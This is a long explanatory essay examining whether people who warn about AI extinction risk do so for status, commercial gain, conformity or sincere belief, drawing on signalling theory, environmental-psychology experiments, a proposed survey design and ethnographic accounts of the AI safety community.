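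Anderson and colleagues also say that to earn status, a person has to seem competent at something others need and willing to use that competence for their benefit. This could explain why an engineer who wants to feel important might warn of danger instead of promising to cure cancer. The promise shows competence, but it also helps sell his product. A warning that might hurt his own company shows that he understands the technology and also makes him look public-spirited. This mechanism is possible, but nobody has shown that it operates here.

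Anderson and colleagues distinguish belonging, which means that others like and accept you, from status, which means that they place you above themselves. A person can be well liked and have little status. This distinction is a problem for the insider-marker version. When the newcomer at a Bay Area dinner gives her p(doom), the others may accept her as one of them without deferring to her. If she wanted only acceptance, conformity explains her behavior better than status-seeking does. She gains status only if giving the figure raises her standing within the group, or if outsiders look up to the group.

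People also seem to want more respect than others get. In a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, *Striving for superiority* found that people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did. Someone who voices concern about AI to gain status should therefore enjoy it less as more people join in.

### What a field honours

Groups admire different things. Anderson and colleagues mention a university research group in which status depended mostly on technical skill and not at all on income. Such differences were central to the work of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He used the word "field" for an area of life with its own contest for position, and "symbolic capital" for honour within it, which he treated as a kind of wealth. Hypergeo, a geographical encyclopaedia, defines symbolic capital as reputation, prestige, credit or honour, and notes that Bourdieu kept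 reworking the term. In *The Forms of Capital* (Bourdieu, 1986), he wrote that such capital is "unrecognized as capital and recognized as legitimate competence". In other words, people who defer to it think they are simply recognising ability.

His best example is French literature. *Autonomy*, a chapter of the book *Bourdieu and Literature*, describes how some writers rejected the buying public around 1830 and began to compete for each other's esteem. They were suspicious of commercial success and could see poverty as noble. They could no longer admit to any motive except devotion to art, perhaps even to themselves. But the esteem they won could later bring them money and official honours. Flaubert, who had a private income, received the Legion of Honour, though he remarked that honours dishonour.

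AI safety may be a small field of this kind, in which researchers gain honour by turning down money. If so, someone who worries about AI risk and gives up a fortune may still be seeking status, because her friends may value that honour more than money.

Bourdieu's theory also gives a reason to expect practices that bring distinction to go out of fashion as they spread. He noted that being able to read brings distinction in a world of illiterates because it is scarce. In *Practical Reason* (Bourdieu, 1998), he observed that aristocrats often give up a practice when other classes adopt it, as happened to boxing in France. The theory would therefore predict that people who took up concern about AI for distinction will lose interest once politicians of every party share it, or move to a more extreme position that still sets them apart.

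The status-seeking theory can be made to fit any behaviour. A critic can say that a researcher wants wealth if she takes the money and honour if she refuses it. To make a testable claim, the critic has to specify whose admiration she wants and what those people admire before looking at what she did.

### When an act tells us something

Anyone can say they are worried about AI. An observer who wants to know whether they mean it needs a costly signal, an act that costs less to people who have the trait it displays than to people who lack it. The economist Michael Spence set out this logic for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Education adds nothing to anyone's output, but an amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones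 *y*/2, in money, time and effort.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he doesn't enrol, but a more productive one does because she spends only 0.75 for the same gain. The employer is therefore right to treat education as a sign of ability, even though it teaches nobody anything. The same sorting occurs at any threshold between 1 and 2, but everyone enrols if the threshold is lower and nobody does if it is higher.

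Warnings about AI can work the same way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher gains 10 from being thought sincerely worried, whether or not she is convinced of the danger. Any researcher loses 1 by signing an open letter. Convinced researchers lose 8 by resigning and unconvinced ones lose 15, perhaps because convinced people find it painful to stay.

| Act | Reward | Net gain if convinced | Net gain if unconvinced | Who does it |
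|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter | 10 | 9 | 9 | Everyone |
| Resigning | 10 | 2 | −5 | Only the convinced |
| Resigning, once it brings fame | 20 | 12 | 5 | Everyone |

Everyone signs the letter, so we can't use signatures to identify who is convinced. Resigning is much stronger evidence, since only the convinced do it. But if resigning makes people famous and the reward rises to 20, even the unconvinced gain by resigning, and we can no longer distinguish the two groups that way.

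The table keeps the rewards fixed, but in Spence's model observers learn from experience. For example, half the staff might be convinced, and the reward of 20 might shrink in proportion to the public's doubt about a resigner's sincerity. If everyone resigned, only half of those resigning would be sincere, and the reward would fall to 10. That is less than the 15 an unconvinced person loses by resigning, so some of the unconvinced would stay. Resignations would settle at one unconvinced person for every three convinced ones, because the reward would then be exactly 15. A resignation would still raise our estimate that the person is sincere from 50 to 75 per cent. We would learn nothing from it only if the public rewarded every dramatic exit equally, sincere or not.

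Spence showed that people may also keep spending time or money on an uninformative signal because others think worse of anyone who doesn't. A researcher might sign an open letter mainly because her absence from the list would look odd.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this to real resignations. First, a researcher with savings and three job offers can leave easily whether or not she fears extinction, so her departure may be better evidence of her finances than of her beliefs. Second, even a perfect signal of conviction would not show why she is convinced, or rule out that she also wants to be admired for leaving.

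Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from indices, which they can't. A person's past record is an index. Amodei, for example, can't change what he said about AI risk in 2013 to please an audience in 2026.

### Motives that people hide from themselves

People can behave as these theories describe without scheming. Spence wrote that a person who gets an education "need not think of himself as signaling". Jiménez and Mesoudi likewise say that people do not necessarily pursue prestige consciously.

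The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others better. A liar has to keep two versions of events in mind and may give himself away through nerves, but someone who believes his own story has neither problem. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson developed this idea in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), arguing that much of what people do in charity, medicine, education and politics serves selfish ends, such as showing off, that people prefer not to notice. If they are right, a researcher could sincerely worry about extinction partly because the worry brings her respect.

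If the desire for status is unconscious, the status explanation is more plausible but also harder to refute, because neither private letters nor honest introspection could rule out that motive in someone who worries about AI risk. The same argument works against anyone, so an engineer who laughs at the idea of extinction may be unconsciously protecting his standing among colleagues who think the subject is silly.

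Self-deception also makes the status explanation harder to distinguish from sincere belief, because a self-deceived status-seeker and someone persuaded by the arguments both think the danger is real. But we would expect the status-seeker's worry to fade if it stopped earning respect, and the persuaded person's worry to fade if the arguments turned out to be bad. In the comparisons below, "sincere belief" therefore means a belief the person would hold even if she gained nothing from it.

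That difference may show in how people act. A belief that exists for the sake of reputation should be strongest where others can see it and it demands little, and weakest where acting on it would take real sacrifice that nobody would notice. But failing to act on a belief is poor proof of self-deception, since many smokers sincerely believe that cigarettes will kill them.

### How to weigh a piece of evidence

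Most facts in this dispute fit more than one explanation. The likelihood ratio measures how much a fact helps us choose between two of them. To get it, divide the probability of observing the fact if one explanation is true by the probability of observing it if the other is true:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | explanation A) ÷ P(evidence | explanation B)

Your new odds are your earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so even a striking fact leaves them unchanged if its ratio is 1.

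Suppose 90 per cent of people who warn about AI risk for status enjoy giving interviews, and so do 60 per cent of those who warn out of sincere belief. The status-seekers are then only 1.5 times as likely to enjoy interviews, so a person's enjoyment of them is weak evidence of status-seeking, though profiles of worried researchers could make it seem damning.

Suppose a group of researchers express as much worry in an anonymous survey as they do in public. We might give that result a probability of 20 per cent if they are consciously seeking status and 80 per cent if they sincerely believe in the danger, so it favours sincere belief by 4 to 1. A reader who began by thinking conscious status-seeking three times as likely as sincere belief should now think it slightly less likely, since odds of 3 to 1 become 3 to 4. But self-deceived status-seekers would also give much the same answers anonymously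 as in public, so the ratio between sincere belief and self-deceived status-seeking is close to 1, and the survey barely helps us distinguish them.

These probabilities are also invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but it still helps to write them down before seeing the result. A critic who would have treated less worry in anonymous answers as proof of posing has to accept that equal worry counts against it. It is also important not to count the same evidence repeatedly, so the testimony of ten friends who became worried through one another is much weaker evidence than that of ten strangers who became worried separately.

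### What the four explanations predict

The table shows what we would expect to find if each explanation were the main one. The last column marks the explanations we can't tell apart using that kind of evidence, because we would expect much the same result from each.

| Kind of evidence | Status | Commercial | Sincere belief | Conformity | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous against public answers | Less worry in anonymous answers if people seek status consciously; little gap if they don't | Less worry in anonymous answers from people with something to sell | Little gap | Little gap if people have absorbed the group's view; less worry in anonymous answers if they are only going along | Sincere belief, absorbed conformity and unconscious status-seeking |
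| Concern before it was admired | Little, except in circles that already admired it | Little before there was a product or company to promote | Some, among people who had met the arguments | Little, except in circles that already shared it | Status, commercial and conformity |
| Concern far from Silicon Valley | Little, unless a local audience admires it | Little among people with no stake in the industry | Some, wherever people study the arguments | Little, unless local colleagues share it | Status, commercial and conformity |
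| Sacrifices nobody sees | Rare | Rare, unless they help the business | Some, larger for stronger beliefs | Few beyond what the group expects | Status, commercial and, mostly, conformity |
| Change when the concern loses favour | People drop it or go quiet | It lasts for as long as it is useful to the business | Belief lasts, though people may voice it less | It fades as the people around them lose interest | Status and conformity |

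Anonymous surveys are the easiest of these tests to run. Experimenters who study status display in other areas also vary who is watching. Such surveys are best at catching deliberate pretence. They do little to distinguish people who thought the problem through from people who picked up the answer from friends, because neither group has anything to hide.

Concern about AI risk that arose early or far from Silicon Valley is better evidence of sincere belief, provided that somebody has checked that the worried person had no admiring audience nearby. None of the three rival explanations easily accounts for a mathematician who worried about AI twenty years ago in a department that found the subject ridiculous, unless he spent his evenings on a forum full of admirers. The absence of concern in a distant place is less informative. People there may never have encountered the arguments, or may have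 found them weak, and neither would show that worried people elsewhere are seeking status.

Sacrifices that nobody sees could be strong evidence against status-seeking, but they are hard to study because researchers can only examine the ones that have become known. The best examples would be sacrifices that someone made long before anyone knew about them, with no reason to expect that anyone would find out. Public resignations don't meet this standard, although what people give up by resigning still matters.

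Status-seeking and conformity are the hardest pair to tell apart because their predictions are nearly the same in most rows. Watching how people respond as a concern becomes common can help. In an office where most people put the risk at 10 per cent, a conformist will drift towards 10, while someone who wants to stand out has a reason to say 50 or call the subject boring. Estimates that converge as a group grows therefore suggest conformity more than status-seeking. But they would also converge if the members shared good evidence, so a researcher would need to know what else the members had learned in the meantime.

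The last row needs an event that changed the reputation of the concern without changing the evidence about the danger. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange in 2022 is a better candidate than the release of a powerful new model, which affects both. The collapse embarrassed effective altruists and deprived them of a major donor, but it had no bearing on whether a machine could escape human control. If people near the movement became less worried that winter, the most likely causes were status and conformity. Staying worried was some evidence of sincerity, though weaker if all of a person's friends stayed worried too.

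## Experiments on concern shown for an audience

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people express concern about AI to gain status. The closest studies examined other questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the opinions of 89 people before and after a Harvard event, but everyone answered anonymously, so their answers couldn't be compared with those of a named group. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed more than 10,000 people headlines about AI, which tests how warnings affect readers rather than why people give them. *Why They're Worried* (2023) asked early signatories of that year's open letter why they had signed, but someone who signed to look important would be unlikely to say so and might not be aware of that motive.

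Psychologists and economists have tried to separate conviction from the desire to impress others in people's support for other causes, mostly environmentalism. The comparison is useful because environmental damage is real whether or not people buy hybrid cars to impress others.

### Green products and an imagined audience

The best-known experiments are by Griskevicius, Tybur and Van den Bergh (2010), in *Going Green to Be Seen*. In the first, some of the 168 students read a story in which they start work at a smart office and hope to be promoted above their peers. The others read about a lost concert ticket, or read nothing. Everyone then chose a car, a household cleaner and a dishwasher, each time between a green product and a more luxurious one at the same price. Of the students who had read the status story, 54.5 per cent chose the green car, against 37.2 per cent of the rest. The results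 for the cleaner and dishwasher were similar, although the dishwasher result was weak enough to be chance. The overall effect was *d* = 0.47, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by about half the typical spread in people's answers, which is close to what psychologists conventionally call a medium effect (0.5).

In the second experiment, 93 students read one of the stories and then imagined shopping either in a store, where others could see them, or alone at home on the internet. The status story made green products more attractive in the store (*d* = 0.48). At home it seemed to make them less attractive (*d* = 0.41), though that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students who had read the ticket story, and so weren't already thinking about status, liked green products equally in both places.

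In the third experiment, with 156 students, the green products cost either about 20 per cent more than the alternatives or about 20 per cent less. The status story made the green products more attractive when they were the more expensive option (*d* = 0.33), but not when they were cheaper. That fits the theory of costly signals, since buying the more expensive product shows that you care and can afford to pay more.

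"Going Green to Be Seen" (2010) reports an experiment in which students read a story meant to make them want status, then chose between environmentally friendly products and more luxurious ones. The story made them more likely to choose the friendly products when they imagined shopping in a store, but not when they imagined shopping online at home. If people talk about AI in the same way, those who want status will voice more worry when somebody they want to impress is listening. But the students didn't buy anything and nobody watched them choose, and the experiment had only about 23 people in each of its four conditions.

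Even if we accept the results, they don't show that the green shoppers were insincere. More than a third of the students chose the green car without being prompted about status, and the story may have led others to choose it who already cared about pollution but slightly preferred comfort. A researcher who thinks AI is dangerous could likewise say so more often or more dramatically because it impresses people, but her concern would still be sincere and might be well founded.

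### Real observers

*Collaborative Registered Replication of Griskevicius et al. (2010)* (Lazarevic, Wagge and colleagues, 2025) repeated the first experiment with 24 student groups in six countries and 3,774 participants, and found no evidence that the status story changed people's choices. The story may have done little to make readers want status. Only one site checked this, and it found an effect of *d* = 0.32, whereas the original tests had reported one of more than 2. The replication is therefore strong evidence against this way of creating a desire for status, but weaker evidence against the idea that such a desire makes people act green. It also didn't repeat the comparison between public and private shopping.

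*Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020) tested that comparison with real observers. Its 176 participants repeatedly chose between a car and a bicycle for simulated trips. Choosing the bicycle meant waiting 10 to 30 seconds longer, while choosing the car wasted electricity by switching on useless lights on the desk. Another participant sat in the next cubicle listening to pop songs, and for about half of the pairs the experimenters removed the wall between the two cubicles.

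People whose neighbour could see them chose the bicycle 62 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for people behind a wall. This small difference was in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts (*d* = −0.15, 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.15). When participants could give part of their fee to an environmental organisation, both groups gave about 50 cents on average.

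The design may have hidden an effect, because choosing the car ended the session sooner, which gave anyone who disliked being watched a reason to waste electricity. The experiment was also too small to detect a weak effect reliably. Lange and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which being observed made people slightly more generous or helpful in general, with a stronger effect when the observers were real. But *When Does Being Watched Change Pro-Environmental Behaviors in the Laboratory?* (Brick and Sherman, 2021) reports three more experiments, with 735 students, in which visibility again had no effect on green purchases, donations or willingness to join a water-saving meal plan. Students with a greater need for status were no keener on the meal plan than others.

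Some support for the theory comes from outside the laboratory. *The Paradox of 'Green to be Seen'* compared shoppers at a high-status sustainable grocery chain with shoppers at a lower-status one. Those at the high-status chain carried more branded bags, and were more likely to buy new ones than to bring their own, which is bad for the environment. Shoppers were not randomly assigned to a chain, so the two groups may have differed in many other ways, such as income. Researchers could look for a similar pattern in AI safety, where people who want to be admired for their concern should prefer recognisable ways of showing it, even when a less visible act would do more good.

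A critic therefore can't cite environmental psychology as proof that people usually exaggerate their concern in public. But the null results don't rule out that people who warn about AI exaggerate theirs. The observers in these experiments were other students, mostly strangers, who had little to offer the participants, whereas an AI researcher may be speaking in front of future employers, funders and friends.

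### The price of a recognisable car

Economists have looked for the same motive in what people buy. The Toyota Prius has an unusual shape that makes it easy to recognise as a hybrid, while some other hybrids look identical to their petrol versions. A driver who only wants to burn less fuel has no reason to pay to be recognised. If the Prius sells especially well where the neighbours admire environmentalists, and nothing else about those places explains it, economists can use the difference to estimate roughly what recognition is worth to buyers.

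Sexton and Sexton (2014), in *Conspicuous conservation*, estimated that buyers would pay between $430 and $4,200, depending on where they lived, to signal their concern for the environment by driving a Prius. Delgado, Harriger and Khanna (2015) compared the Prius with hybrids that look like ordinary cars and estimated the value of the signal at $587, or 4.5 per cent of the car's value.

These studies have an advantage over the experiments because the buyers were spending their own money. But economists can't assign people at random to green towns. Residents may buy a Prius because their friends recommend it, which would be conformity, or because people who like unusual cars also like living there. The estimates also measure what people pay to look green, not how much they care about the environment, and looking green could be worth most in towns where most people sincerely care.

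The tenfold range illustrates that a signal's value depends on the audience, as the value of stating a high p(doom) would. The estimate of 4.5 per cent also shows that a buyer can pay something for status while nearly all of the price is for the car. Similarly, a status motive could exist without explaining much of the concern about AI.

### Moral grandstanding

Warning of extinction is more like making a moral argument than buying a dishwasher, and psychologists have also studied status-seeking in moral argument. Moral grandstanding is the use of moral talk to gain status. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2019) defines it by motive, much as a false statement is a lie only if the speaker means to deceive. Two people can therefore give the same moral speech when only one of them is grandstanding, and the grandstander may believe every word. So critics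 can't identify grandstanding about AI just by quoting what somebody said.

Grubbs and colleagues built a questionnaire of ten statements and gave it to nearly 7,000 Americans in six surveys. Six statements are about prestige, such as "My moral/political beliefs should be inspiring to others." The other four are about dominance, such as sharing beliefs to make opponents feel ashamed. People were more willing to admit to seeking prestige than dominance. In the first five surveys, they averaged between 4.0 and 4.6 out of 7 for prestige and about 2.5 for dominance.

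People who scored higher on the prestige or dominance scale reported more conflict over politics and morality, such as losing friends or fighting on social media. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 for prestige and from 0.34 to 0.63 for dominance, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In a follow-up a month later, dominance scores helped predict conflict, while prestige scores helped predict growing closer to a friend over shared beliefs. Neither scale was consistently linked to left-wing or right-wing views, but people with strong views on either side scored somewhat higher on prestige.

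If that last pattern also holds for AI, the people most eager for admiration would include some who are certain of doom and some who put the risk at zero. Grandstanders may also try to outdo each other with ever stronger claims, so one sign of status-seeking would be a group whose risk estimates rise with each conversation even though nobody has learned anything new.

But the questionnaire is a poor way to tell whether a particular researcher is a grandstander. It relies on people to know their own motives and admit to them. Any sincere campaigner would also agree with several of its statements, such as the one about hoping your beliefs will make other people want to share them. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone would almost certainly hope for that. The surveys were also not experiments, and none varied who was listening.

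### A study that could be run

A direct test would be to tell a random half of a group of AI researchers that their answers will appear under their names, tell the other half that they will stay anonymous, and then ask everyone to estimate the risk of extinction. This is practical, since *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey experiment on AI researchers about how a company should act if its model seemed to have experiences. The organisers would have to decide beforehand what counts as high concern, for example an estimate of 10 per cent or more.

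The number of people needed depends on the size of the gap. Suppose that 60 per cent would voice high concern in public and 45 per cent in private. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170 people.

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The middle bracket measures how much the answers vary. Since the formula divides by the square of the gap, the number of people needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. A gap of 7.5 points would require about 690 people in each group. That gap is roughly *d* = 0.15, the largest benefit of an audience that fits well with the results of Lange and colleagues.

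The study could find a false effect if people drop out when they learn that their answers will be public. Suppose the audience has no effect and 45 per cent of both groups are highly concerned, but a quarter of the named group drop out. If everyone who leaves is among the less worried, 60 per cent of those who remain will express high concern, a 15-point gap even though nobody changed an answer. The organisers should therefore get everyone's consent to both conditions before assigning them to one, and report how many withdrew.

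Fear of ridicule could push the answers the other way. A researcher whose colleagues think extinction is a silly subject may give a high estimate anonymously and a low one under her name. If half of the named group hope for admiration and half fear mockery, the two effects could cancel out, leaving the average the same as if everyone had answered honestly. A better experiment would use two named groups and tell one that people in AI safety will see their answers, and the other that sceptical colleagues will. The invented percentages below show how many might then express high concern.

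| Anonymous | Named, worried audience | Named, sceptical audience | What the pattern would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 45 | Sincere belief, although absorbed conformity or unconscious status-seeking could look the same |
| 45 | 60 | 45 | Status-seeking, or going along with the group |
| 45 | 45 | 30 | Sincere belief that some people hide for fear of ridicule |
| 45 | 60 | 30 | People adjusting to whoever is listening, for approval or to avoid ridicule |

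To separate status-seeking from conformity, the organisers could also tell some participants what their colleagues typically answered and see whether their answers move towards or away from that figure. Comparing people with and without shares in AI companies would help test the commercial explanation. Sincere concern could also produce a gap between named and anonymous answers, because someone who wants the world to act might round her estimate up when she thinks the public will read it.

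Even the second pattern in the table would support only part of the critics' claim. If 60 per cent express high concern in front of admirers and 45 per cent do so anonymously, about three-quarters of the concern voiced in public would remain without the audience.

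## What observers and insiders report from the AI safety community

Until somebody runs such a study, the closest evidence comes from people who have spent time among AI researchers and written down what they saw. A visitor can learn what a group rewards by noticing, for example, whether the most popular parties are full of researchers with impressive results, and which opinions get odd looks. She will have a much harder time learning why a guest thinks AI might kill everyone, even if she asks him.

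### From promises of immortality to warnings

The religious-studies scholar Geraci did some of the earliest fieldwork on belief in superintelligent machines. His book *Apocalyptic AI* draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. He mainly studied popular science books, above all those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil, who promised that people would one day copy their minds into machines and live forever, and that even the dead might return as simulations.

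Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compared modern books about AI with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both describe people suffering in a flawed world, a great and unstoppable change coming soon, and eternal life afterwards in better bodies. Almost none of the modern authors believed in God, but Geraci argued that they used themes of salvation to give their books "cultural authority".

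Geraci also argued that the books influenced people with money. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with helping to double federal spending on nanotechnology. National Science Foundation officials organised conferences where many participants accepted the books' promises. When Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA site with funding from Google, more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate course. Nanotechnology had other supporters, so the books may have had little to do with the spending, but Kurzweil clearly gained much deference.

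Geraci studied promises of immortality, though, not warnings of extinction. An author who promises readers that they will live forever is offering something most of them want. We can't tell from his success whether he would have gained as much by telling them that they were going to die.

The admiration also seems to have come mostly from outside the profession. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. In a survey advertised on a robotics website and elsewhere, 30 per cent of enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, but respondents were self-selected. Geraci didn't accuse these writers of posing, and he credited them with "intellectual honesty" about their spiritual aims.

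A little over a decade ago, Mark O'Connell spent some months in San Francisco, London and Oxford, listening to the warnings of a group he calls the Cassandras of Silicon Valley. The visits led to his book *To Be a Machine* (2017). In The Irish Times in September 2026, he remembers a small, vocal group, many of whom worked in AI, who were convinced that it would very likely wipe out humanity without specific safeguards. Their ideas were still on the fringe, so they had little to gain from the wider public by holding them, although they could win admiration from one another.

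O'Connell didn't believe them then and doesn't now. He thinks the warnings feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment, which is the commercial explanation. But he bases that on how the industry behaves in 2026, not on anything he describes seeing ten years earlier. He recalls that the people he met on his visits were so convinced that it seemed to him a kind of madness. He also has a small grievance against Anthropic, which he says owes him several thousand dollars from a copyright settlement.

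### A community with its own institutions

The group that O'Connell visited has since become much larger. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community forms and keeps itself going. They looked at its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that its ways of recruiting people and its ways of producing knowledge reinforce each other.

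One account begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a student club, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate the future of AI. The discussions persuade her to make a career of reducing AI risk. She takes a job building language models, and in her spare time she reads papers from the forums about making them safer. Then she realises that the community that shaped her biggest decisions is also influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments. Money from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund helped the community grow in 2022, and the community outlasted the fund.

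The student's story can be explained without a desire for status. She may have adopted the worry because the people she liked already had it, which would be conformity. Or she may have found the argument convincing and then looked for people who took it seriously, in which case the friendships resulted from her belief. An observer who met her only afterward could not tell which had happened.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, summarises the study as an ethnography that found close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Close networks and jargon are signs of a tight community, and many hobbies and professions have both. Reliance on reputation is better evidence of status, since it means members believe some people more readily because of who they are.

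People can also gain status by winning prizes or becoming known for accurate forecasts. But they earn these honours by doing something well, whereas the status explanation requires that people be rewarded for being worried. Forecasting is a particularly bad way to gain status by predicting doom. Someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2030 will look foolish if they are wrong and won't be alive to get the credit if they are right. Forecasters could still earn a reputation on nearer-term questions, and people might then defer to them about extinction too. Some prizes even reward dissent. For example, effective altruist groups have twice offered five-figure sums for the best criticism of their own work.

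In a group where nearly everyone worries about AI risk, the worry may be more like a condition of entry, and members then compete to do the best research. Conformity would then explain why some of them worry, and the desire for status would explain why they work so hard.

Even so, members of the community disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many gave the standard answer, that the main threat is an AI with the wrong goals taking over. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. This is evidence against strict conformity among experts, though a student who needs a mentor may find it harder to disagree.

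### What earns a reputation

Reputation matters more where claims are hard to check. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations at some length, but readers will often have to judge whether a result is sound by who produced it.

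Some insiders criticize how the community judges research. *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends peer review to a community that relies heavily on forum comments and upvotes. Others have complained that personality and celebrity influence which research people admire, and that researchers can gain status by publishing quickly, inventing impressive terms and claiming a large contribution. These are serious complaints about how researchers promote their work, but a researcher could do all of these things while privately putting the risk of extinction at one per cent.

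Hiring offers a more direct reward for concern. *casebash's Shortform* argues that AI safety organisations should be more careful about whom they hire, because when people leave and use what they learned there to speed up AI, other members lose trust in the organisation and funders have less reason to support it. If employers follow this advice, applicants have a good reason to sound worried about AI. But the reward is a job more than admiration, and we would expect the same policy from employers who sincerely fear AI.

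Much of this competition takes place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, without academia's burdens and perhaps without some of its advantages. Someone can therefore become well known within AI safety but remain unknown to most professors.

AI safety has become more respectable at academic conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The category includes work on interpreting AI models and preventing their misuse, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that more researchers fear extinction. But an ambitious student can now choose the subject for ordinary career reasons, so the choice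 is weaker evidence of her beliefs than it was ten years ago.

### Berkeley in February 2023

*The Seeker's Game*, a collection of short anonymous portraits, describes how members of the AI safety community experience the competition for status. Its author visited Berkeley in February 2023, formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked casually with about thirty, most of whom had some involvement in AI alignment. The portraits draw on the experiences of about ten people and use names mostly borrowed from Shakespeare. The author asked these people to correct the drafts and, months later, recorded whether they still agreed with what they had said.

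Hamlet, a young safety researcher, came to find mentors, but he is so afraid of seeming dumb that he keeps quiet except for an occasional sophisticated remark. Brutus minds when people don't invite him to parties, and he fears that rivals who work on their prestige will get ahead of him. His concern about parties is reasonable, because Valentine met well-known alignment researchers at an after-hours office party, and their ideas might help his own research. Valentine heard about the party only because he happened to run into an established professional.

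The most damaging story comes from Ulysses. At a party he heard a high-status member of the community, whom the author calls King Lear, talking with an acquaintance about social tricks for gaining power and how to appear to be doing more good than they were. This is close to the conscious status-seeking that critics describe, although the two were discussing how to look useful rather than how to look worried about AI. Ulysses later said he didn't think the incident was representative.

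No one in the portraits gains standing by giving a higher p(doom). Several people hide their alarm because they fear it would hurt them socially. Othello suspects that a friend's work at an AI lab might end civilisation, but finds it too awkward to tell him. Taurus kept his doubts about Google's support for Anthropic from his friends there, partly because he might want a job at the company himself. If alarm reliably impressed people in this community, both men could easily have gained standing by voicing theirs.

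Adrian's experience complicates Cegłowski's claim that outlandish ideas bring credibility. Adrian likes to ask whether there could be a global consciousness, but he became more careful about raising the question after getting enough weird looks at parties. An outsider might find it no odder than the idea of a machine that kills everyone. The community evidently admires only some strange ideas, and newcomers have to learn which ones they are.

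Two of the men describe their concern as something painful they face alone. Antony keeps starting to imagine futures in which doom is very likely, then flinching away. Ajax deliberately imagines the deaths of everyone he loves so that wishful thinking won't cloud his work. Both spoke to an interviewer about it, but only anonymously, and neither seems to enjoy feeling important.

The portraits contain better evidence of conformity than of status-seeking. Romeo had spent years among people who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived, and arriving in Berkeley felt like coming home. Fang finds it hard to ask whether effective altruism does more harm than good, because most of his friends and colleagues belong to the movement and he fears they would drift away if he left. That fear gives him a strong reason not to change his mind, and it has little to do with being admired. A reader who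 had stayed in the area remarked that at nearly every social event, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the same office.

The author asked people about opinions that were hard to voice and about anything that made them feel alienated, which probably made the community look less happy than it is. The author also included some stories because they were surprising. Ten people's answers to such questions can show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are.

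Another participant, Richard, explains why even a larger study would be difficult. When he asks people in the community about their life decisions, they give him arguments and seem to play down the social reasons, so he can't tell how much of what they say is signalling. Richard knows these people and sees them often, so a visiting researcher is unlikely to do better.

### Across the bay in San Francisco

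Berkeley's alignment researchers are a small part of the technology industry, and elsewhere in the industry their worries can be embarrassing. The writer Jasmine Sun studies the industry by interviewing AI researchers and, as she puts it, eavesdropping at house parties. In *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, a 2025 essay on San Francisco slang, she wrote that being a "doomer" or a "decel" (someone who wants to slow technology down) is "the lowest-status thing a person can be". She was describing a place that cares a great deal about rank, where one young man at a book club was ashamed that his OpenAI bonus would bring him only an extra $300,000.

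In June 2026 she qualified this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, saying that the contempt for doomers came mainly from investors and start-up founders, who think that progress always depends on new technology. It was weaker in the AI labs, where many people are doomers themselves. She had noticed a fashion for "vice signalling" among start-ups, such as one company's boast that it would replace all human labour. People there can look important by announcing the damage they will do, without pretending to regret it. Qureshi, the interviewer, adds in a summary that technical safety research has suffered less from the contempt, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have raised the alarm.

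A researcher who gives a p(doom) of 20 per cent might therefore impress her colleagues but lose standing with investors. This weakens any simple claim that fear of AI brings status in Silicon Valley. The fear could still mark someone as an insider, since holding an opinion that outsiders despise can show that a person belongs to the group. But Sun gave the interview three months before Coxon became famous, and the investors may have changed their minds since.

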